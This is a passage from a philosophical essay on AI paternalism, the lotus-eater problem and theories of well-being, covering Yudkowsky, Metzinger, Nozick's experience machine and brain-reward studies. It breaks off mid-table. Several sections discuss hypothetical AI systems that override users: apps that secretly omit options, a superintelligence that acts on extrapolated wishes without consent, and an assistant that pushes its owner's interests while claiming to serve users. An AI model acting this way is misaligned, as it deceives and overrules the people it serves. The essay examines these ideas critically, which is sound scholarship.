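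Consent is the more interesting difficulty, because users install these apps themselves. Kühler imagines an app that suggests meals, detects signs of a food intolerance, and leaves certain ingredients out of its recipes without telling the user. She agreed to use the app but not to that omission. He compares the app to a friend who has permission to give advice but hides good options because he thinks they would do no good.

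Kühler uses a concert to illustrate the difference between means and ends. If a friend orders a taxi because she thinks the bus will be late, she corrects the means, but if she keeps someone at home because she thinks the concert is a waste of time, she replaces the end. He argues that a health app can't distinguish correcting a means from replacing an end, because health is its only goal and it has nothing to compare health with. If the librarian's assistant were a sleep app, it would treat her bedtime as just as important on the night of her sister's wedding as on any other night.

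He thinks some forms of AI paternalism might be acceptable if designers justified the definition of health they use and translated the system's conclusions into reasons that users can understand. Two years earlier, in *The Limits of Empowerment*, Morley and Floridi (2019) proposed treating health apps as digital companions that mediate between patients and those who care for them, partly to reduce the risk of medical paternalism.

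### What people would want if they knew more

A more ambitious proposal is for an AI to act on the informed preferences of all humanity. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, introduces it with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. It is actually in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A does what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

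A superintelligence would extend this to everyone. It would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought better, were more like the people they wish to be, and had matured together. It would then act where those wishes agreed. Yudkowsky uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain such a wish to the person as they are now. Fred's wish for box B is very close, because he would agree as soon as someone opened the lid. A wish he would understand only after years of education is more distant, and he might find others incomprehensible.

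Yudkowsky rejects almost all hard paternalism between humans, because he thinks people predict one another badly and are too fond of meddling. A friend shouldn't extrapolate Fred's wishes past the point where Fred would readily agree, and should accept Fred's decision if he has heard the argument and still disagrees. Yudkowsky doesn't apply the same rule to a superintelligence. In his view, a genie that explains why a wish is fatal and then grants it because Fred insists has done something close to murder.

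To limit the interference, Yudkowsky wanted extrapolated wishes to count for much more when they forbid something than when they demand it, with the difference growing the further the wishes are extrapolated. But later in the same essay, he doubted whether this rule belonged in the initial design. He also accepted that the system might sometimes affect people who hadn't consented. In a later restatement, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, he recommends the idea only to builders who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with a complicated target.

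The proposal doesn't fit neatly into the division between means and ends. An extrapolated librarian might give up crime series altogether, which changes an end, but her reasons would be her own. Ben-Moshe, in *Internal and External Paternalism*, distinguishes interference based on a standard within a person's own outlook, such as her "ideal" self, from interference based on an outside standard. Extrapolated volition is internal if the extrapolation is accurate. *Coherent extrapolated dreaming* doubts that anyone could tell whether it is, because we have no theory of what makes something capable of becoming wise. A simulated librarian who had thought for a thousand years might be either wiser than the real one or only stranger.

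### Do any of these positions lead to the lotus?

An AI that corrects only people's means and leaves their ends alone would not have given the lotus to Odysseus's men, because they wanted to go home and the fruit would not have helped them get there. But if someone's only aim in life were to feel good, Conly's standard could allow an AI to force an electrode on him if nothing else worked as well, though such people are probably rare. The limit to means also offers no protection if the AI may first change what people want and then serve the new wants, so the AI must serve the ends they had before it interfered.

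Replacing people's ends leads to the lotus only if pleasure is what makes a life good, as hedonism holds, or if implanted desires count as much as any others. A paternalist with a richer idea of the good would take the lotus away from people who want it. The retired woman who made an informed choice to keep playing an immersive game after a week's trial might find that her assistant cut her off after an hour. Dworkin describes an argument for such a ban that doesn't need a full theory of the good. The state might forbid drugs that destroy the mind because taking them would end a person's autonomy, much as Mill argued that people should not be allowed to sell themselves into slavery. An AI that accepted this argument would take users away from the lotus even if they wept, as Odysseus did with his men.

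Extrapolated volition is harder to judge. Yudkowsky gives four explanations of why Fred should get box B, which holds the diamond: he would be happier with it, he would be satisfied afterwards, he wanted the box with the diamond, and he would have chosen box B if he had known the facts. Suppose a box C contains the lotus. Fred would be happiest with box C and would never regret it, so the first two explanations support giving it to him. The other two don't, unless a fully informed Fred would want the lotus more than the diamond. Yudkowsky doesn't need to choose between the explanations when only the diamond is at stake, because all four support box B, but they can support different boxes once the lotus is available.

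His definition relies mainly on what informed people would choose, which is the safer test. He also wants to avoid a comfortable prison, and cites "With Folded Hands" as an example of a lost future. But one of his safeguards is that the system should change its rules if it predicts that people will scream later. People given engineered pleasure would not scream, so this safeguard would not be triggered, and their protection would depend on whether the system had correctly predicted what they would have said beforehand.

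### Metzinger's compassionate machine

Anti-natalism is the view that coming into existence is bad and that people should therefore stop having children. In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)* (2017), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger imagines a superintelligence that shares our values and that people recognise as better than they are at both science and ethics. It finds that conscious creatures suffer far more than they notice, and that relieving suffering is more urgent than adding joy. Since nobody can suffer from not existing, it concludes out of compassion that it would be best for future beings never to exist.

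In Metzinger's story, people can't accept this because evolution gave them an "existence bias", which makes them do almost anything to go on living. The machine decides to act benevolently. Metzinger doesn't specify what it would do, but he imagines it gently explaining its results and asks how we would argue against them. He assigns the scenario no probability and offers it only as a tool for thinking.

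This is not quite paternalism, because the machine would overrule would-be parents to spare people who would never exist. But it does show how a theory about bias can dismiss every objection in advance. If people cling to life whatever it is like, their protests are no evidence of whether life is good. The bias doesn't show that life is bad either, only that people would want to live even if it were. The conclusion depends on how the machine measures and weighs suffering. Metzinger denies that there are moral facts for it to discover, so someone who gives joy more weight isn't necessarily mistaken.

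He also mentions that the machine could instead change how our brains work so that life contains more good than bad, or so that we no longer divide experience into pleasure and pain. This would be close to the lotus-eater scenario. Wild animals would go on suffering, and he thinks people would probably go to war against this machine too.

### Objections and replies

In *Paternalism*, Arneson (1998) describes a practical argument against overruling people, separate from the appeal to a right of autonomy. The argument is that a policy of allowing it has worse results over time than never allowing it. Mill offered a reason to expect this, that each person knows their own feelings and circumstances best.

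*Liberal AI* (Sunstein, 2026) takes up this argument from knowledge, which Sunstein finds in both Mill and the economist Friedrich Hayek. He argues that choice engines can make up for people's missing information and biases while preserving their autonomy. That is plausible for the fuel costs of a car, but less so for the librarian, who may have had bad news that evening and not want to lie awake in the dark. The assistant could find out by asking her, as a soft paternalist would. Sunstein also concedes in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that choice engines might show behavioural biases of their own.

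The Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* responds to *Liberal AI* that a choice engine's greatest danger is that it works. If the librarian chooses well 70% of the time and her assistant 90%, she would be sensible to defer to it, but after some years of deferring she might choose well only half the time on her own. Sunstein can answer that she remains free to refuse its advice. She would still be free to, but she would have less and less reason to, and Mill would say that her judgement had wasted away. Kühler similarly worries that people who blindly trust health apps may become childlike.

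Another objection is that designers have their own interests. If the company that sells the assistant also owns the streaming service, the assistant may encourage the librarian to watch another episode and claim that this serves the librarian's well-being. Sunstein admits that self-interested actors could use choice engines to exploit people's ignorance and biases, and he calls for regulation. Conly thinks the dangers of giving the state more power are either unlikely or controllable. Her reply relies on courts and elections, which restrain a government more directly than they restrain a company. Laws and developers' own rules could narrow that gap.

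Finally, a person needs some way to appeal. Kühler's demand for understandable reasons would help, because the librarian can't dispute a decision that nobody can explain to her. Yudkowsky proposes that a "Last Judge" might look at the future the superintelligence would produce and answer yes or no before it starts. After that, he thinks the superintelligence shouldn't argue with people or even show them its reasoning, because they ought to work out their own philosophy. It would still change course if it found that humanity, suitably extrapolated, wanted it to. But anyone who objected would be appealing to the system's own estimate of what people would want, in which their objection would be only one piece of evidence.

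## Does a good life need more than good experiences?

Robert Nozick argues that a good life needs more than good experiences. In "The Experience Machine", a section of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagines a device that stimulates people's brains so that they think they are writing a great novel or making a friend, while they float in a tank. They choose two years of experiences from a large library, then come out briefly to choose the next two years. While they are inside, they don't know that none of it is happening. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody has to stay out to look after others. Nozick asks whether you would plug in for life, and expects you to say no.

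He gives three reasons for staying out.

1. People want to do certain things, and not only to have the experience of doing them.
2. They want to be a certain sort of person. Nozick thinks that someone who has floated in the tank for years is neither brave nor cowardly, because there is no longer any way that he is. He calls plugging in "a kind of suicide".
3. The machine confines people to a man-made world, and many want to stay open to something deeper. Nozick thinks this explains why people argue so fiercely about mind-altering drugs, which some regard as small experience machines and others as a way to reach a deeper reality.

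These reasons apply less clearly to the lotus. A sailor who eats it sits on a real beach with real friends and need not believe anything false. But the first two reasons still count against eating it, because he gives up things he meant to do and perhaps some of his character.

Nozick also considers improved machines. One would turn people into whoever they wanted to be, and another, the result machine, would produce in the real world whatever they would have achieved themselves. The result machine closely resembles a very capable AI assistant. What disturbs Nozick most about all these machines is that they live people's lives for them.

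In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick returned to his experience machine and made the choice to plug in permanent. He had "friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy" supply the machines, a role much like that of a kindly AI. He didn't object to plugging in briefly, which might teach people something or give them pleasures that are fine in small doses.

### From refusing the machine to rejecting hedonism

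Philosophers disagree about what exactly the argument is. Fred Feldman, in *What we learn from the experience machine* (2011), suggests that the passage may work like a Rorschach test, because different readers find different arguments in it. The simplest version infers that reality is good for people from the fact that most people prefer it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* rejects this inference, since most people also value wealth and it doesn't follow that anyone who doesn't is wrong. It considers an argument from the best explanation more convincing:

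1. If hedonism is true, a machine that gives someone more pleasure than ordinary life also gives them a better life.
2. Most reasonable people would refuse the machine, even when told to ignore their duties to others.
3. The best explanation is that contact with reality matters to them for its own sake.
4. The best explanation of *that* is that contact with reality really is good for them.
5. So something other than pleasure is good for people, and hedonism is false.

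Premises 2 and 3 follow *Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018), which lists empirical objections to both. Experiments can test these two premises, but they can't do much to support premise 4, the weakest step, because people's choices don't necessarily show what is good for them. A woman might stay in an exhausting job because her late father founded the firm, even if she knew that leaving would make her life better. Her choice shows that she cares about the firm, but not that the firm is good for her. Silverstein's objection about the two meanings of "matters" concerns the same step. Hedonists would face the same problem if the answers had gone the other way, because a large majority for the machine wouldn't prove that only pleasure benefits people.

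By 1989 Nozick had partly changed the argument. He wrote that connection to reality is important whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it is important. In this version, people's refusal to enter the experience machine is only a sign that they have noticed something valuable. A hedonist can reply that they haven't noticed anything, and the argument then depends on whether something else explains the refusals at least as well.

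### People who learn they are already inside

One rival explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) cites experiments in which students received a mug or a chocolate bar at random and could swap it for the other at no cost. About half should have wanted to swap, but only about 10% swapped. People who refuse Nozick's machine may likewise prefer their current lives just because they already have them.

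To find out, researchers can make the machine the status quo. Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student in philosophy, did this in 2010 with a story in which a man comes to your door. He tells you that someone mistakenly plugged your brain into an experience machine meant for another person, and that everything you remember came from a program. You can stay in the machine, in which case he will erase your memory of the conversation, or go back to your real life.

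The Chronicle of Higher Education reported the results, which came from undergraduates who had never studied philosophy. Of those told nothing about their real lives, 54% chose to leave the machine. Of those told they were really prisoners in a maximum security prison, 13% chose to leave. Of those told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, half chose to leave. Each group had 24 students, according to *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018), so the gap between 54% and 50% is a single student. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives only the 13% and compares it with the large majority who refuse Nozick's machine. That makes the effect look much bigger than it was, because the students in the prison group were choosing between the machine and a cell.

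De Brigard concluded that people value the life they have, even if it is virtual. *A Response to The Experience Machine* (Ross, 2022) recounts a follow-up in which De Brigard warned some participants that life outside was not at all like the life they knew, and 59% of them chose to stay.

These figures count against the view that nearly everybody prefers reality. They also count against the view that people care only about pleasure, since such people would have left for Monaco in large numbers. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that the reversed story has its own bias, because if people cling to the status quo, making the machine the status quo will inflate the number who stay.

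Basil Smith argued in 2011 that the students may not have been biased, because leaving meant losing everyone they had ever known, and it is reasonable to want to keep one's friends. He gave a more varied group of people in two countries a similar case that put more emphasis on having to start again, and 71% chose to stay.

### Boris and the stranger's choice

Dan Weijers, a philosopher working in New Zealand, ran larger experiments to remove these distortions. For *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), he surveyed four first-year classes, two in marketing and two in philosophy. Each student read one of seven versions of the story. Of the 79 who read Nozick's original, 66 (84%) preferred reality. About a third of those who refused had disregarded part of the story, for example by doubting that the machine could supply the promised bliss. Others mentioned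 responsibilities to other people, which Nozick had told them to ignore, or thought it would be depressing to come out every two years.

Weijers then changed the case in steps. Removing such distractions raised the share choosing the machine by 16 percentage points, and asking about a stranger instead of the reader raised it by another 12. The last change added 12 more. In this version, a stranger called Boris has just found out that he has spent half his life in an experience machine without noticing the switches between it and reality, and that nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He now has to choose the machine or reality for good. Asked what would be the best thing for Boris to do for himself, 55% of 77 students chose the machine. In an earlier run with slightly different wording, 60% of 124 did.

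*Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being* (Stevenson, 2018) describes how hedonists use results like these to argue that there is no widespread intuition against hedonism. But Weijers thought his final version gave no strong evidence for or against hedonism.

Rowland explains how a majority could favor the machine without accepting hedonism. Boris's life in the machine would be far more enjoyable than his real one. Someone could think that reality is good for Boris but that so much extra pleasure outweighs it. Rowland calls this view pleasure-weighted non-hedonism. De Brigard's results fit it fairly well, since many more people gave up reality when their real life was in prison than when it was in Monaco.

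So Rowland made the two lives equally happy and asked 81 people recruited online. This time 73 of them, or 90%, said that Boris should choose the real life. This is weaker evidence against hedonism than it looks, because the design has a flaw known as the freebie problem. Suppose a woman is 99% sure that only pleasure matters. Each life contains 100 units of pleasure, and if she is wrong about hedonism, reality adds another 10. The real life then has an expected value of 100.1 and the machine 100, so she should choose the real life even though she is almost certain that hedonism is true. Rowland's survey also didn't offer "equally good" as an answer. He replies that participants explained their choices, and that only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. That helps with the missing option, but if someone chooses reality because she gives up no pleasure by doing so, we learn very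 little about how much she values it.

### Pills, families and philosophers

Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) varied the device and found that 29% of people would accept a short version of the experience machine, while 53% would accept an experience pill. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the pill a different thought experiment, because it changes how people feel without changing what they perceive. Someone who takes the pill still lives in the real world but enjoys it more than the facts warrant. The pill is more relevant to lotus-eater scenarios, since Homer's fruit and most of the drugs and implants in this debate are closer to a pill than to the machine. An AI that wanted people's agreement would also be much more likely to get it by offering the pill.

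Weijers later asked 140 Americans online, all with at least a high-school education, about a permanent place in a machine that serves one person and supplies improved versions of their favourite people. 42% said that accepting would be best for them. He told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already accepted places in machines of their own, and 68% said they should accept. He took this to mean that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable. But the percentages don't measure how much people value reality, because a slight preference for it counts the same as an overwhelming one.

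Weijers (2019) argues in *There's No Place Like Home* that people matter more to us than reality or familiar places. In his thought experiment, every other human has gone, and you can either stay in your own surroundings or continue your relationships with simulated copies. He expects readers to choose the copies but gives no data. If he is right, a lotus-eater scenario could accelerate without anyone changing their mind about what matters. The first people to enter would leave the real world emptier, and some of those who had refused while their friends were outside would then accept.

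Among the 140 people in the first of these surveys, those who had felt depressed in the past week were more likely to want the machine, as were those interested in virtual reality. Weijers warned that he had tested many possible predictors without correcting for the number of tests, and neither link was significant in the second survey, so both may be due to chance. If the link with depression is real, a yes is hard to interpret, because the people readiest to agree would include many whose lives are going badly. They might be choosing relief over a better life that they can't currently picture.

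Some philosophers have dismissed these surveys because they think trained thinkers are better at following a thought experiment's instructions. Guido Löhr (2018) tested this and found that philosophers were only slightly more consistent than other people across several versions of the machine. Among those who chose reality, 46% of philosophers and 39% of laypeople rejected part of the story or added to it. One philosopher wrote of being unable to ignore "my husband and son", although the story was only about the chooser's own good. Philosophers who have spent their careers with the standard objection to hedonism may also have learned from textbooks which answer is expected.

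Kelly Inglis (2021) described a world in which every sentient being is plugged into a machine that supplies a constant, heroin-like high with no virtual world. Only 5.3% of her participants, at a Chinese university, thought this was a good future that we should try to achieve. That is close to a plain rejection of utilitronium and the dopamine drip, but asking about the whole world's future invites people to think about morality, and participants may also have found the picture disgusting or dull. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, by contrast, De Brigard (2025) still holds that status quo bias and aversion to risk may explain why people refuse to plug in. He adds that users of virtual worlds such as Second Life already find meaning there.

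### Choosing for someone else

An AI considering whether to give people engineered pleasure is in the position of the students who chose for Boris, because it won't enter the tank itself. Of the changes experimenters have made to the story, the switch from choosing for oneself to choosing for a stranger is therefore the most relevant to what an AI might learn from human judgements.

Suppose an AI applied the majority answer about Boris to 100 students like the ones in Weijers's survey. It would put all 100 in the machine. Yet when Weijers asked students about themselves in the improved version of the story, only about a third thought the machine was best, so about two thirds of the 100 would have said no. The AI could still truthfully report that it had treated them as most people would recommend treating a stranger.

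Weijers designed the stranger version on the assumption that people choose more rationally when they are less involved. That may be right, since Boris's adviser isn't frightened of electrodes in his own brain. But people also know less about what matters to a stranger. They often buy chocolates for a colleague they hardly know because they don't know what else the colleague cares about. The students knew nothing about Boris except which of his experiences he had enjoyed, so it isn't surprising that they gave enjoyment a lot of weight.

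Nozick's other case of choosing for someone else leads to the opposite answer. In 1989 he asked parents to imagine that their children will live much like Feldman's deceived businessman, happy and never detecting the deceptions around them. Few parents would call this a wonderful life. But this case has a bias too. Everyone around these people is treacherous, unlike in an experience machine, and a parent might recoil from the treachery more than from the false beliefs.

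An AI that knew someone well would be as distant from them as the stranger but have more information than most parents, and no experiment has tested a chooser like that. The 12-point effect is also uncertain. If each group had about 80 students, the true effect could easily be half or twice as large.

Even a precise figure would be weak evidence about whether it is acceptable to impose the machine on someone. The students were judging what Boris should choose for himself, not whether they could push him into the tank if he refused. A student who recommended the machine might be horrified by that idea, since people often give advice they would never enforce. Smith also complained that someone filling in a form can't adopt the state of mind of a person who really faces the machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that calm answers may be better evidence of what is valuable.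 That is a reasonable reply for a philosopher testing hedonism, but an AI dealing with an actual Boris can ask him, and calm answers from strangers are a poor substitute for his own.

### The lotus and the addict

The lotus separates theories of well-being more sharply than the experience machine does. People in the machine keep their desires but don't know they are unmet. A woman in it still wants real friends and wrongly believes she has them. The lotus would remove that desire. A theory that bases well-being on satisfied desires can therefore easily explain why the machine is bad for her, but has great trouble explaining why the lotus would be.

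A hedonist would approve of the lotus for as long as the pleasure lasts, unless they discount repeated pleasures, as Bramble does. A hedonist can also approve of very mild pleasure if there is enough of it. In a lecture on well-being, Kraut (2024) discusses Nozick's machine alongside McTaggart's oyster, a puzzle much like Crisp's choice between Haydn and an oyster. If a human life lasts 90 years and contains 50 times as much pleasure per day as the oyster's, the oyster will have had more pleasure in total after 4,500 years. An AI that simply added up pleasure, and could keep people alive indefinitely, might give them a life like the oyster's. A hedonist can avoid this conclusion with Crisp's reply about Haydn, but Nozick questioned the adding itself. He thought most people would give up some total happiness for a life that gets better over time rather than worse.

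Desire theory can explain why the experience machine would be bad for most people, because they want real friends and real achievements. But it implies that the minority who want the machine would be better off in it. The explanation also assumes that people's desires must actually be fulfilled. In one version of the theory, a life goes well if people *believe* they are getting what they want, so an AI could meet that standard by giving Odysseus's men a convincing dream of Ithaca.

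A more serious difficulty comes from a case in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagines offering to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. You will wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful, but it will become very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. The injections bring no pleasure either. He will give you a lifelong supply, and apart from the injections you will live just as you do now.

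Suppose a desire theorist scores a life by adding the strengths of its satisfied desires and subtracting the strengths of its frustrated ones. Now suppose Parfit addicts you to a drug. Each morning you crave it with a strength of 10, and you satisfy the craving. Every day you also wish, with a strength of 3, that you were free of the drug, and this wish goes unmet, so each day adds 7 points. After 40 years you are 102,200 points better off than if Parfit had left you alone. Parfit found this conclusion implausible, and almost everyone agrees, since creating a desire just to satisfy it seems pointless.

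His remedy was to count only global preferences, those about one's life as a whole or a large part of it. The addict wants a dose each morning, but if he compares life with and without the drug, he prefers life without it. The cravings then don't count, so the theory gives the right answer.

This remedy doesn't work for the lotus-eaters, because they prefer their new life as a whole to their old one, whereas Parfit's addict still wishes he were free of his addiction.

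| Theory | Experience machine | Parfit's addict | Lotus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Better off | No better off | Better off while the pleasure lasts |
| Desire theory, adding up every desire | Worse off if they strongly want reality | Better off | Better off if the new desire is strong enough |
| Desire theory, global preferences held beforehand | Worse off if they would have refused | Worse off | Worse off |
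| Desire theory, global preferences held afterwards | Worse off if they still want reality | Worse off | Better off |
| Objective-list theory | Worse off unless pleasure makes up for the losses | No better off | Worse off unless pleasure makes up for the losses |

A desire theorist could condemn the lotus by counting only the preferences people had before it changed them. But people's aims also change for good reasons. A man who wanted only to be rich at 20 may be happily teaching at 45, and it would be odd to call his life a failure because his younger self would have despised it.

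She could instead ask what fully informed sailors would have preferred beforehand. That is a better test, but it is hard to carry out. A sailor who only hears the pleasure described may not understand what he is turning down, and once he tastes the fruit to find out, his preference is no longer one he had beforehand. The remaining option is to discount desires that formed in the wrong way, which requires an account of which ways are wrong. The theory would then rely on something like autonomy or consent to decide what is good for people.

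Objective-list theory doesn't have this trouble, because friendship and knowledge stay on the list after people stop wanting them. Its difficulty is deciding what belongs on the list. Parfit's examples of possible entries include knowledge, the development of one's abilities, and having children and being a good parent. The legal philosopher John Finnis (1980) lists life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion. An AI working from Parfit's examples might regard a contented childless woman as missing something, and one working from Finnis's list might think the same of atheists.

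An objective-list theorist can answer that people discover what is on the list rather than write it, as with the truths of arithmetic, and that they may get it wrong. This is a fair answer in philosophy, but the designers of an AI would still have to write down some version of the list, or train the system on the judgements of people who disagree. If they settled the matter by a vote, a thing would count as good for everyone because most people wanted it, and the minority would lose the protection that an objective list seemed to offer.

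The designers would also need to decide how much each good on the list counts. Pleasure is on most people's lists, and Rowland's pleasure-weighted view is a kind of objective-list theory. Suppose friendship, knowledge and achievement are together worth 40 points to a sailor, and his ordinary pleasures are worth 20. If the lotus removes friendship, knowledge and achievement but raises pleasure to 70, it leaves him 10 points better off. Someone who rejects hedonism may therefore still have to approve of the lotus if it is pleasant enough.

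Parfit suggested a way to avoid this at the end of his discussion. Perhaps pleasure alone isn't worth much, and neither is knowledge or love without joy, but enjoying things that are worth enjoying is very good for people. On this view, a stronger dose of lotus wouldn't help the sailors, because they have nothing worthwhile to enjoy. An AI would also have less reason to force people into friendships and studies they hate. But the view still needs a list of which enjoyments count.

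### What could change someone's mind

A better experiment would offer two unfamiliar lives, one real and one in the machine, so that neither was the status quo. Both would include the same family and friends, and people could answer "equally good". The experiment would vary the extra pleasure in the machine to measure how much of it people would give up for reality. If large majorities in many countries gave up a great deal of pleasure, for their own sake and after learning about the biases, hedonists would have more to explain away. Nozick's followers would lose the observation their argument starts from if most people gave up no pleasure once they could keep their friends.

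Hedonists could also test their own explanations. Silverstein thinks people learned to value reality because deception usually ends badly. If so, people who have spent years in virtual worlds without coming to harm should care less about reality than others. The finding about interest in virtual reality fits this, but it would fit equally well if people who already cared little about reality took up the technology. Following the same people over several years would help separate the two explanations.

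A hedonist could accept all of these results and still say that people are wrong about what benefits them, and so could an opponent of hedonism. Surveys measure what people value, but the disputed step in Nozick's argument is the inference from what people value to what is good for them. Asking only people who have tried both kinds of life would not settle the dispute either. The men in Odysseus's crew who ate the lotus had tried both, and all of them wanted to stay. A hedonist will take their answer as good evidence about the fruit, while Nozick would take it as evidence of what the fruit had done to them.

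## Can someone consent to a pleasure that changes what they want?

We can infer that the sailors enjoyed the fruit from their wish to stay only if we assume that people enjoy what they keep choosing. They usually do, but since the 1950s researchers have found ways to make animals, and a few people, keep choosing something whether or not they still enjoy it. This also affects consent, because a person's repeated choices are often the only sign that they still agree.

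### Rats that worked for a current

*The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* (Pallikaras and Shizgal, 2022) traces the research to the psychologist James Olds noticing that a rat kept returning to a place where it had received a pulse of current in its brain. In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, Olds and Milner (1954) then let rats deliver the current themselves. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* describes the design. For three hours, each press of a large lever in the rat's box sent a brief current to an electrode in its brain, and for a separate half hour the lever did nothing. If a rat pressed more while the lever worked, Olds and Milner concluded that the site was rewarding. Rats with electrodes in the septal area, near the middle of the brain, pressed regularly for long periods. Rats with electrodes at some other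 sites did all they could to avoid the current, and at many sites it made no difference.

In *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, Olds (1958) described rats that could press a pedal to send electric current into their own brains. When the pedal delivered no current, a rat soon pressed it no more than about five times an hour. With current at the best brain sites, it pressed up to 7,000 times an hour. One rat kept up more than 2,000 presses an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. To compare the current with food, Olds made rats cross a grid that gave their feet increasingly painful shocks. Well-fed rats running for brain stimulation put up with far more pain than rats running for food after 24 hours without it.

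Olds wondered whether the rats were only repeating a movement because the box was small, so he put the pedal at the end of a maze and timed the first run of each day, before the rat had received any current that day. The average fell from over 100 seconds on the first day to 12 on the fourth, so the rats remembered the current and went looking for it. Some rats did reach a limit, however. One with an electrode further forward in the brain pressed 1,000 times a day whether it had the pedal for an hour or the whole day.

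These experiments measured how hard a rat would work, but they couldn't show whether the rat felt pleasure. People can say what they feel, but their reports turned out to be hard to interpret too.

### Patients with a button

In the 1960s and 1970s, the psychiatrist Robert Heath and his group at Tulane University tried similar experiments on patients. *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”* (Koivuniemi and Otto, 2014) discusses a 1963 article in which the group put electrodes in eight parts of a 35-year-old man's brain and gave him a lever and a button to work them. The article never mentions that he agreed to this. Koivuniemi and Otto call brain stimulation mind control if whoever runs it deliberately changes someone's behaviour without their consent, and they count this experiment as an example.

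Heath's best-known patient was a 24-year-old man called B-19, whom he was treating for depression and also trying to make heterosexual. Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* reports that B-19 pressed the button some 1,500 times in three hours, while Gizmodo gives 850. He protested when the session ended. Heath reported that the current gave him feelings of pleasure, alertness and warmth. The psychologist Kent Berridge reread the records in 2004 and doubted that B-19 had felt pleasure, because he never said that he felt wonderful. Gizmodo adds that a button that produced great pleasure shouldn't need pressing every twelve seconds or so. According to the BBC's *The science of addiction*, Heath had also noticed that B-19 never said this, and wondered whether he was just poor at expressing his feelings. The dispute rests on the few words of one unhappy patient who can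 no longer be questioned.

A later patient did report pleasure. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986), quoted at length in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), describes a 48-year-old woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode to treat chronic pain. The current also produced erotic sensations, especially at three quarters of full power with short bursts at the maximum. At worst, she used it all day, stopped washing and neglected her family. She tampered with the device to get more current, kept using it despite several episodes of racing heartbeat, and developed an ulcer on the fingertip that turned the dial. At times she begged someone to limit her access, but each time she soon demanded the device back. During the last two years, she had frequent attacks of anxiety and was almost completely inactive.

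Someone who counted only the hours she spent on the device would conclude that she loved it, but she had made two opposite requests.

### Wanting and liking

Berridge and his colleague Terry Robinson explain such behaviour by distinguishing liking from wanting, which people usually treat as the same thing. Liking is the pleasure of a reward. Wanting, in their sense, is the pull exerted by a reward or a reminder of it, and a person need not be aware of that pull. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews the evidence.

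In the 1980s most researchers, including Kent Berridge, thought that the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure. Berridge tested this by watching rats' faces, because rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. He and his colleagues destroyed 98 to 99% of the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains. The rats stopped eating, drinking and pursuing any other reward, but they still licked their lips as usual when the researchers put sugar solution in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue and eat more food, with no sign that they liked it better. People with Parkinson's disease, who are short of dopamine, also give normal ratings to chocolate milkshakes, even when they lack the motivation to seek out pleasures.

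Robinson and Berridge think that repeated drug use makes the dopamine system of vulnerable people overreact to anything connected with the drug. They come to want the drug more, whether or not they like it more, and this can last for months or years after they stop taking it. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for salt water or another for a dose of cocaine too small to feel. They said both buttons were worthless and that they were pressing them equally, but they kept choosing the cocaine. Parfit's imagined drug, which creates a craving but no pleasure, is therefore less far-fetched than it sounds.

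Other researchers dispute parts of this theory. Some think that addicts take drugs mainly to escape withdrawal, and others that drug-taking becomes an automatic habit. Robinson and Berridge answer that people relapse long after withdrawal has ended, and that addicts who have to find money and a dealer every day are solving new problems, which they couldn't do by habit. The theory's account of the brain-stimulation cases is less certain. Pallikaras and Shizgal report evidence that electrodes in a well-studied reward pathway mainly excite fibres that don't carry dopamine, and they propose that these fibres and the dopamine system drive the pursuit of rewards by separate routes. If so, findings about dopamine may not fully explain why a rat presses a lever.

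However that dispute is resolved, if people can want something without liking it, choosing it repeatedly doesn't show that they enjoy it. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) cites a related mathematical result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that nobody can work out both what an agent prefers and how rational it is from its behaviour alone, without making assumptions about what counts as good for it. B-19's presses could have come from a man who loved the sensation and chose sensibly, or from one who got little from it and couldn't stop.

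An AI that learned from people's choices would have the same problem, and it might be more likely to find ways to make people want something than ways to make them like it. Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, write that a large, widespread brain system produces wanting, while a few small "hotspots" produce pleasure. An AI searching for whatever brings people back would presumably come across the large system more often. Researchers have begun running trials to test whether AI companions have this effect.

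Hedonists can accept all of this, since on their view a lotus that made people want it without liking it would do them no good. But the difference between wanting and liking is no argument against a lotus that people enjoy, and at least one patient's implant seems to have offered him something like that.

### The man who asked to be a little happier

Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an extract from a book by the science writer Lone Frank, describes a 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. Surgeons had put electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a central part of the brain's reward system, and the stimulation had helped. When the battery needed changing, he went to a hospital in Tübingen, where the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried different voltages and asked him to rate his well-being and anxiety from 1 to 10.

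| Voltage | Well-being | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
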